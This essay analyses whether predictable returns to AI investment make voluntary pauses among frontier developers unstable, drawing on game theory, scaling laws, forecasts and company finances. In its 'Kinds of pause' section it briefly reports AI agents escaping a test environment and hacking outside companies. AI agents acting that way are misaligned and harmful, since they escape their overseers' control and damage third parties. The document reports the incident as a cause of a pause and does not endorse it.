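# Do predictable returns to investment make voluntary pauses unstable among AI developers?

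## What is a voluntary pause, and what would make one unstable?

In a voluntary pause, a company stops developing or deploying more capable AI models without a law requiring it to. The pause may last for a set time or until some condition is met. The relevant companies are the frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others), which train the most capable models of their time. They improve their models largely by spending more on computing power, data and training, which the industry calls scaling. Some of their leaders also believe that the models may soon become too dangerous to build at full speed. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,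 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Suppose two rival developers of about equal strength are each deciding whether to pause or develop their next, more capable model. If both pause, they avoid some risk of a disaster that would hurt them both, and neither loses ground to the other. If only one pauses, the other gains customers, investors and a technical lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of the July statement acknowledged this problem, saying that no single company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

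### Kinds of pause

A unilateral pause is one that a developer makes alone, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI paused its model training in 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause. In a joint pause, several developers stop together under an agreement. Pacing is a milder form of either, in which developers continue only as fast as safety work advances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with steps that one company could take alone, steps for the industry to take together and steps for governments to take worldwide. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training.

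Developers can also make a pause conditional, and some promise to stop if their models become too dangerous. The best-known promises of this kind appear in responsible scaling policies, which link the capabilities of a developer's models to the safeguards it must have in place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met. Until the danger arrives, a developer gives up nothing by keeping such a promise, so a few years without breaking it are weak evidence that the developer will keep it once the danger arrives.

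The other condition is that rivals pause too. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a meaningful pause would need major companies in different countries to act together under common rules, and that restraint could collapse if one side feared falling behind, according to DigiconAsia. This condition considerably limits a developer's exposure, because the developer can resume once it finds out that a rival has continued. Under an unconditional pause, it would stay behind for as long as the rival continued.

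### Two developers, four outcomes

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and they would show the two developers' choices in a small table. Each letter stands for what the developer on the left gets.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | R (both pause) | S (it pauses alone) |
| **Developer continues** | T (it continues alone) | P (both continue) |

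In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the letters stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. The ranking of these four payoffs matters most, and a simple model shows what determines it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which can stand in here for pausing and continuing, respectively. The country that finishes first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because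 of the added danger.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is one quarter. If both developers pause, each expects half of 10 plus half of 2, so R is 6. If only one continues, it expects three quarters of 10 plus one quarter of 2, which is 8, minus *c*, the cost of the danger. The one that paused expects 4 minus *c*. If both continue, each expects 6 minus *c*.

| Cost of the danger (*c*) | T | R | P | S | Game |
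|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

When the cost is 1, a developer whose rival pauses gets 7 by continuing and 6 by pausing. If the rival continues, it gets 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. Each developer therefore continues whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 5 when they could have had 6 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since T (7) > R (6) > P (5) > S (3).

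When the cost is 3, a developer does better to pause if its rival pauses (6 against 5) and to continue if its rival continues (3 against 1). R is now above T, so the game is a stag hunt, named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game changes when *c* equals (½ − *x*)(A − B), the extra prize a developer can expect from continuing while its rival pauses, which is 2 in this example.

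A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither developer can do better by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma has one, where both continue. The stag hunt has two, both pausing and both continuing, and both developers prefer the first. An agreement is stable if no party gains by breaking it, after accounting for how the others would respond. In a single round nobody has time to respond, so a pause is stable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. When the same developers face each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can sometimes keep a pause stable even in a prisoner's dilemma.

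A pause in a stag hunt needs no penalties, but it may need a lot of trust. At a cost of 3, a developer gains 1 by pausing if its rival pauses too and loses 2 if the rival doesn't, so pausing makes sense only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. At a cost of 6, that threshold falls to one third. A pause that only just qualifies as a stag hunt is therefore fragile, and a believable rumour of secret training could end it even though both sides wanted it to last.

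### Which game are developers playing?

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual explanation for why a pause would be unstable, but pausing can put a developer at a disadvantage without creating one. Axios called the situation a "classic" prisoner's dilemma. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) traces the argument to Amanda Askell and colleagues, who held in 2019 that well-meaning developers face a prisoner's dilemma if building AI responsibly costs anything extra. In the stag-hunt row above, pausing reduces a developer's chance of arriving first if the rival accelerates, but both pausing is an equilibrium because the danger outweighs what either could gain by breaking away.

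*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes two writers' view that no pause could hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind forever, so each side would be too tempted to break out of any agreement. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The essay responds with a model in which nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and suffers a loss D if it does not. If *q* is the chance of losing control, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)W − *q*D, which is negative when *q* exceeds W/(W + D), making the game a stag hunt.

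Ash's 50% threshold is then correct only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A commenter on the essay objected that victory might be as good as doom is bad, and that fast progress might decide whether an ageing decision-maker dies or lives more or less forever.

The result may not carry over to companies, because ratios like nine or 99 come from counting the loss of humanity's future, which a company that cares only about profit would not count. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms, each of which loses only its own future profits in a disaster. If such a firm's future is worth 10 and winning would double that, it stands to gain 10 or lose 10, and the essay's formula again gives a threshold of one half. It is unclear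 how closely real developers resemble such a firm, since the people who run them would also have to live through the disaster.

Others dispute that racing benefits those who race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the usual case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but reject the payoffs it assumes. They think its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, then a race for it also raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that developers can move very fast even when doing so is not in their own selfish interest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on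 the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China but finds that cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

A third possible game, deadlock, is worse for a pause than either of the others. Both sides prefer racing together to pausing together, so they have nothing to agree on. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that is a deadlock in any single round, with T at 2.4, P at 2, R at 1 and S at 0.6. But the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each, while two who never do expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the total risk passes about 13%, both players would do better if they both always chose safety.

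The two sides disagree mostly about quantities. They can use the same table and still reach different conclusions because they make different estimates of how bad a disaster would be for whoever is deciding. Most of the models describe two states, often equally matched. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one side lead and found a range of conditions in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races anyway because it sees a small chance to overtake. They also expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more players, and the AI industry has more than two frontier developers.

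### Stable on paper, lasting in fact

Whether a pause is stable depends on the developers' incentives, which don't fully determine how long it lasts. A stable pause can still fail if one developer misreads another or a new product suddenly changes the payoffs. Developers may also keep to an unstable pause for years because breaking it takes time to prepare or because their leaders believe in it.

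The first prisoner's dilemma experiment showed this gap between theory and behavior. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of RAND had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Theory predicted that the players would defect every time, but they did not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The survival of a pause therefore does not prove that its incentives were sound, and a stable pause may still collapse for other reasons.

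### Four properties of returns

Returns to investment are what a developer gains in capability, revenue or market position by spending more on development. People who call AI's returns "strong" or "reliable" may mean any of four properties, which affect a pause in different ways.

The size of a return is how much the spending brings in. In the RAND model, raising both prizes by 100, so that A is 110 and B is 102, does not change which game the developers are in, because the condition depends only on the gap between the prizes. In Fudenberg and Koh's setting, larger profits can even favour restraint, because a disaster would destroy more profit.

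The gap between A and B measures rivalry, the extent to which one developer's gain is the other's loss. If the gap narrows from 8 to 2, the temptation to continue alone falls from 2 to one half. A loss of just 1 from the danger is then enough to make pausing together an equilibrium.

Growth here means that the next round of spending will bring more than the last. It makes an early lead more valuable, but it also gives both developers more future profit to protect. Fudenberg and Koh separate growth from rivalry by using one rate for how much a firm's profit rises with its own progress and another for how much it falls with its rival's.

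Predictability is how closely a developer can forecast its returns before it spends the money. It is different from the size of the returns, since even enormous returns can be hard to forecast.

The thesis to test is that predictability makes voluntary pauses unstable. A developer that can forecast what its next model will earn knows what a pause would cost. Its investors know too, and it can assume that its rivals have made the same calculation. The main competing thesis is that pauses are unstable because of the size of the returns and the rivalry between developers, and that predictability has no effect. The RAND model fits this competing thesis because its prizes are expected values, so a certain 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20 count as the same A. But this is an assumption of the model, and a developer or lender who dislikes risk would prefer the certain 10. Predictability cannot be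 enough to break a pause by itself, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how progress will raise their profits and still hold back if disaster is likely enough.

Roussel and colleagues come closest to supporting the thesis. Their model varies technological uncertainty, and they conclude that certainty encourages racing. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal rivals, suppose racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. By their formulas, racing against a rival that pauses raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 82% when uncertainty is low, but only to 68% when uncertainty is twice as high. At low uncertainty, pausing becomes the better reply once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. At the higher level, the threshold falls to about 0.8 times. But greater uncertainty in this model also weakens the effect of racing,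 so the average gain from breaking the pause shrinks along with the certainty of getting it. To isolate predictability, one would have to hold that average gain fixed and vary only the spread of possible results around it.

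## How predictable are the returns to building larger AI models?

A developer's forecast of what its next model will earn depends on several steps. Spending more on computing power lowers the model's training error. A model with lower error is usually better at useful work, customers pay for some of that work, and the developer may keep part of that revenue as profit once rivals have responded. Developers can forecast training error very accurately. Forecasts of ability and revenue are much less accurate, although most of the recent mistakes have been underestimates.

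### From money to computing power

The detailed accounts Anthropic published in October and November 2026, before selling shares to the public, give an unusually close view of this first link. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, so it knows the price of most of its computing power well in advance.

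The price of unplanned capacity is much less predictable. Demand exceeded Anthropic's plans in the third quarter of 2026, and the company rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's admission that this "costs significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts.

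Suppliers may also fail to deliver. *Anthropic, Amended*, from the analyst newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that the prospectus warns that some suppliers depend on borrowed money and that capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if lenders pull back. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic while competing with it, and the company worries that they could put their own needs first, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A developer can estimate how much computing power it will have in a year, but the estimate will hold only if other companies stay financially sound.

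### Predicting training error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its training error, or loss, is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that this error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), text and computing power. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold increase in scale. According to the paper's fitted curve, ten times as much computing power, used efficiently, cuts the error by about 11%.

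Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model grew, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

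The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted error is about 1.937. Making both the model and the training text ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing power. The two terms then fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted error falls to 1.814. This means that the probability the model assigns to the right token rises from roughly 14% to 16%. Nothing in the formula implies that anyone would pay a hundred times as much for that improvement.

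Hoffmann's results also showed that developers can follow a smooth curve and still use their computing power inefficiently. Kaplan's fit implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, with a similar amount of computing power. For two years developers had been building models too large for their training text, and once they corrected this, they got better results for the same money than the old curve had predicted.

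The constants are less certain than their many digits make them look. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data from one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the formula. With their constants, the same hundredfold increase lowers the error by about 0.09, rather than the original 0.12.

Even so, a developer that fits a curve to its own small models can predict a larger model's error very accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final error based on models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main training run began, and it closely matched the result. A developer can therefore estimate an expensive run's training error for a very small part of the run's price.

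### From error to useful ability

Customers pay for what a model can do, not for low training error. OpenAI also used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test, and the forecast was close. On another test, models had to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers typically know a larger model will be better overall, but not which particular abilities will appear, or when. For example, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion did so 80% of the time. The predictable overall improvement still lowers the risk of investing in larger models.

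This combination is awkward for a pause because general improvement attracts investment, while the danger usually lies in a particular ability, such as breaking into computer systems. A developer may therefore be fairly confident that its next model will sell but have little idea whether it will be dangerous.

Some developers expect more from scaling laws than the published formulas predict. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". The formulas predict a model's error, which falls by less and less as computing power is added. Inferring general capability from that error relies on past test results. Amodei's belief matters to a pause even if it is wrong, because he runs one of the companies that would have to pause.

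Developers now also improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to test whether the results of this training follow a predictable curve. They found S-shaped curves that level off at a ceiling, and their best training recipe followed its predicted curve in a run of 100,000 chip-hours. But different recipes had different ceilings, and some that looked better in small trials did worse in large ones. The forecasts also concern problems like the ones the model practised on, which may be very different from the tasks customers want done.

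A third way to spend computing power is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it reported that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily each time it multiplied the computing power used in training or in answering. The gains from both newer methods therefore seem somewhat regular, though researchers have studied them for less time and over a narrower range than the original scaling laws.

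### How forecasts compare with results

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

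Forecasts for 2025 had smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median answers with the results at the end of that year.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
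| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks (Epoch AI) | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises (Epoch AI) | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |

In the two FrontierMath rows, the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, although he says he was more bullish than most. So some people forecast this benchmark well while others did not. Todd says he got it wrong because progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often split the difference between it and the older, slower trend.

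Forecasters did worst on mathematical discovery. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for frontier developers' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion a year, which he thinks may prove too high. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to finish three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Models reached that level in April, but Todd's own forecast of six hours seemed on track in October.

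A developer can make the right decision about whether to train a model even if it badly underestimates the return. Suppose a training run costs 10, the forecast return is 15, and the actual return could be anywhere from 15 to 60. The forecast may be far too low, but the developer is still right to invest because the return always exceeds the cost. Such returns are predictable enough to guide that decision, though not in the sense that a developer can forecast them with little error.

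Underestimates of the returns matter more to a promise to pause. A developer that expects to give up $2 billion by pausing may sign an agreement fairly readily, then find when the time comes that it is giving up $5 billion. The larger loss makes the agreement harder to keep, and an accurate forecast would have discouraged the developer from signing.

The people who decide on pauses may also forecast better than the table suggests. Todd estimates that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what company leaders expected within six would have forecast well. If leaders know this about their own predictions, much of the apparent surprise disappears for them. They still cannot rely on their errors always being in their favor. In February 2026 Amodei described what would happen to a developer that bought computing power for tenfold yearly growth but grew only fivefold, or got its growth a year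 late: "then you go bankrupt" (quoted in Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

### From revenue to lasting profit

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times its revenue a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Rijo, Cape Fear Advisors and Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the amended prospectus that allow a comparison with the second quarter.

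| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

The company could forecast its revenue a few months ahead much more accurately than its profit. It had told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to press reports collected in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Revenue was 6% higher than forecast and profit was 74% higher. The company then made a loss in the third quarter, mainly because of the expensive short-term computing power and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Profit is a small difference between revenue and costs, so a modest percentage error in forecasting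 either one can be larger than the profit itself.

Even revenue is hard to predict a year ahead. Cape Fear Advisors used the same accounts to make two projections of Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters. The total is $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace.

Returns are hard to predict partly because a developer's profit depends on what its rivals release and charge, while its training error depends only on what it does itself. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Meanwhile, Google's newest model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks, according to Deutscher. According to the title of Kahn (2026), Anthropic's S-1 "makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute", and its customers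 "can walk at any time".

OpenAI's accounts look worse. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion and its costs were $34 billion, according to leaked figures cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). The models themselves may still make money, since a growing developer pays for its next model out of the sales of its last one, but a loss like this does mean that outsiders have seen little proof of lasting profit at either company. Investors still put $81 billion into Anthropic's share sale that November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

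### Rent, debt and ageing chips

By early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, to be paid over roughly two decades. About $213.8 billion of this depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, or is in cancellable contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total only $67.8 billion, so Anthropic needs either revenue growth or its reserves to meet its bills. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

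One group of Anthropic's leases, for data centres dedicated to its own use, requires $125.2 billion of rent over five years, according to Forlini. Once all of those data centres are running, six weeks of rent will come to about $2.9 billion. Anthropic owes this rent whether or not it pauses, so the rent is not itself a cost of pausing, but a long lease prevents a developer from saving money while it waits. Suppose a developer loses 100 in sales during a pause. If it rents chips by the day, it can return some and save 60, so the pause costs it 40. If it has signed a five-year lease, it saves nothing and the pause costs the full 100.

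Debt has a similar effect but adds a deadline, because lenders can demand payment and push a paused developer into bankruptcy, whereas shareholders can wait, at some loss, for it to resume. Anthropic's exposure to debt is partly indirect, because several of its suppliers borrow to build what it has agreed to rent.

People in the industry disagree about how much more lenders will provide. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic, wrote in October that debt markets had nearly closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. If he is right, a pause that reduced a developer's revenue would come when refinancing was already difficult.

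Depreciation is the loss in a machine's value as it ages. A company that buys a chip for $30,000 and writes it off evenly over five years loses $6,000 a year on it, or about $690 in six weeks, even if the chip sits unused. The true loss may be greater early in a chip's life, before cheaper and faster chips arrive. A developer that rents chips does not record this loss, but the owner has to recover it through the rent. In a joint pause, everyone's chips lose value at the same time, so all developers lose money, but depreciation does not put any of them behind another.

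The cost of a pause depends heavily on how much notice Anthropic has. Since it books most capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, it could prepare for a pause with that much warning by signing fewer contracts. A pause that begins because a model has failed a safety test would come with no warning. Some capacity is easier to drop, because either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Ending those agreements could reduce the cost of a six-month pause, but the notice period is too long to help with a six-week one.

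### What six weeks of delay costs

In 2026, for example, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its computing bill for the 92-day third quarter was $9.863 billion, or $4.5 billion per six weeks. That covers all of the company's computing, including research and the models that customers are using, so it is an upper limit on the cost of leaving machines idle for six weeks at third-quarter prices.

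The shares in this table are assumptions. The actual figure depends on how much capacity the company had reserved for the delayed run and how much of that capacity it could use for other work.

| Share of all computing reserved for the run | None reused | Half reused | 90% reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.1 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 50% | $2.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion |

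Anthropic could probably reuse much of a training cluster to serve customers. It has spent years building software that places work on different makers' chips across several suppliers, as Forlini describes. That doesn't prove that it can turn a cluster over to customers within days, but it certainly had enough demand. In the third quarter, the company was so short of capacity that it spent $5.0 billion on expensive extra computing, or about $2.3 billion every six weeks.

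A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished the first stage of training on some new models and be moving the machines to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. If so, idle capacity would cost the company almost nothing, and the delay would be weak evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices.

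A delay probably costs a developer more in lost sales than in idle machines. If revenue grows by 47% a quarter, it grows by about 19% in six weeks, so a developer whose whole growth path slips by six weeks earns about 16% less at any later date than it would have. That is a loss of $4 billion in a quarter that would have brought in $25 billion. With growth of 10% a quarter, the loss would be about 4%, or $0.8 billion in a quarter that would have brought in $19 billion. Both figures are probably too high for a delay to one model, since part of the growth comes from models already on sale, but they could be too low if customers leave for a rival for good. Anthropic's managers can work out the cost of idle capacity quite closely because they know how many chips they have reserved, but their estimate of lost sales could differ fivefold depending on the growth they expect.

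## Does predictability itself tempt developers to defect, or only the size of the returns?

Suppose a developer in a joint pause has one chance to break it and would gain $2 billion on average by doing so. The gain might be a certain $2 billion, or the developer might have equal chances of losing $8 billion and making $12 billion. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average, would break the pause in either case. If the average were a loss of $2 billion, it would keep the pause, however predictable the loss was. Making returns more predictable without changing their average therefore doesn't affect such a firm's decision.

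Real developers rarely face a choice that simple. They can often put off a decision until they know more, they need other people's money, and they compete with the same rivals repeatedly. Under these conditions, predictability can matter, but it sometimes strengthens a pause.

### The value of waiting

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, building now brings an average net gain of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen brings $386, so the firm waits. If it had to build now or never, it would build now.

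If the price were certain to stay at $100, building now would still bring $300, but waiting would bring only $273 because the same profit would arrive a year later. The firm would no longer wait, even though the average return is the same as before. In this example, waiting pays only if the price could move by more than about $33 in either direction. With smaller moves, the firm would either build even after a price drop or avoid too small a loss to justify the delay.

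A developer should wait for news only if the news could change its decision about whether to train a model. If a training run is sure to return more than it costs, the developer has no reason to wait, even if it doesn't know how large the profit will be.

Outside such examples, news arrives all the time, and a firm has to decide how good a project must look before it invests. Economists call this a real-options problem because the firm's chance to invest resembles a financial option it can use now or keep for later. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel first derived the solution, and *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) derives it more simply.

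A project costs *C*, which the firm cannot recover, and its value *V* rises and falls at random by percentages. The firm chooses a trigger, the value at which it will invest. A higher trigger means a larger profit, but the firm will probably wait longer for it. If the value starts at V₀, the firm has to multiply the eventual profit by (V₀/V)^β to allow for the expected delay. It therefore chooses the *V* that makes this as large as possible:

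(V₀/V)^β × (V − C)

Raising the trigger by 1% cuts the first factor by about β% and raises the second by about V/(V − C)%. At the best trigger the two effects cancel, so β = V/(V − C), which gives

V* = C × β/(β − 1).

β depends on the discount rate ρ and the volatility σ, roughly the typical size of a year's percentage change in the project's value. If that value has no trend, β is the positive solution of ½σ²β(β − 1) = ρ.

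With a discount rate of 4% and volatility of 20%, β is 2. Suppose the project costs 1 and is currently worth 1. A trigger of 1.5 gives a profit of 0.5, which is worth 0.22 today after allowing for the delay. A trigger of 3 gives a profit of 2, which is also worth 0.22 today because the wait is longer. The best trigger is 2, which gives a profit of 1, worth 0.25 today.

The trigger rises to 3.73 times the cost at 40% volatility and falls to 1.42 times at 10%. It approaches the cost itself as volatility approaches zero. These differences are large for realistic levels of uncertainty, since Pindyck notes that the yearly volatility of a project's value can easily exceed 20% or 30%. They do not depend on risk aversion.

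A developer that could train a model worth 1.7 times its training cost would rather wait if volatility is 20% or 40%, so a pause hardly constrains it. At 10% volatility, the developer would rather start at once, so a pause stops it from doing what it wants, even though the average return is the same. This is good support for the thesis that predictability undermines pauses.

The argument applies only to money the developer has not yet committed. Suppose 0.6 of the training cost is rent it owes whether or not it trains the model, and the chips would otherwise earn nothing. Only 0.4 is avoidable, and 1.7 is more than four times that, above even the trigger for 40% volatility. A developer with long leases may therefore want to train at once, however uncertain its returns are. If it could use the chips to serve customers instead, the income it would give up by training counts as part of the cost,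 and waiting becomes more attractive again.

### How rivals erode it

While a developer waits, its rivals may take customers it hoped to win. Pindyck suggests that a steady loss from waiting can represent competitors' entry and expansion. The table applies the same formula, again with a 4% discount rate, to three rates of loss and shows the trigger as a multiple of the cost.

| Volatility | Waiting loses nothing | Expected value falls about 4% a year | Expected value halves every year |
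|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.73 | 2.28 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Without rivals, cutting the volatility of a project's value from 40% to 10% more than halves the value at which a developer would start it. If the project loses half its value every year, the same cut barely changes that threshold, because the developer would start almost any profitable project immediately at either volatility.

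A steady loss only roughly represents a rival that can respond. Grenadier (2002) modelled firms that invest strategically and found that competition "drastically erodes the value of the option to wait". Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, studied two firms that add capacity bit by bit. If both invest whenever the market price reaches a fixed level, they fall into a "preemption trap", in which each tries to invest before the other and the net value of new investment is zero.

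Uncertainty still delays investment in this trap. Under Steg's formula, with the 4% discount rate, 20% volatility and no expected growth, the firms invest only when the price is twice what would cover the cost of capital if it lasted. At 10% volatility, they invest at 1.42 times that level. They need this margin because new capacity stops the price from rising further, but nothing stops it from falling. So greater predictability would speed up investment even when competition has taken away the profit from waiting.

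Whether AI developers behave this way depends on how much they gain by being first. If each new model adds a little capacity to a shared market, uncertainty can still slow everyone down. If the first developer to build a much better model gets most of the profit, the last column of the table is probably a better guide. Steg also found that firms can preserve some of the value of waiting if they respond to each other's actual capacity, since each knows that investing more will lead the other to invest more too. To respond this way, each firm has to be able to see what the other is building.

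### Racing without knowing the prize

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the extreme case, in which the winner takes nearly everything. Two sides race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Earlier research gave some reason to expect caution, because Weeds (2002), as Tan recounts, found that enough uncertainty can lead two rivals to delay together.

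In Tan's model, the side that deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the AI is safe and the leader wins *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each side *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the two expected payoffs are:

Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever pV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

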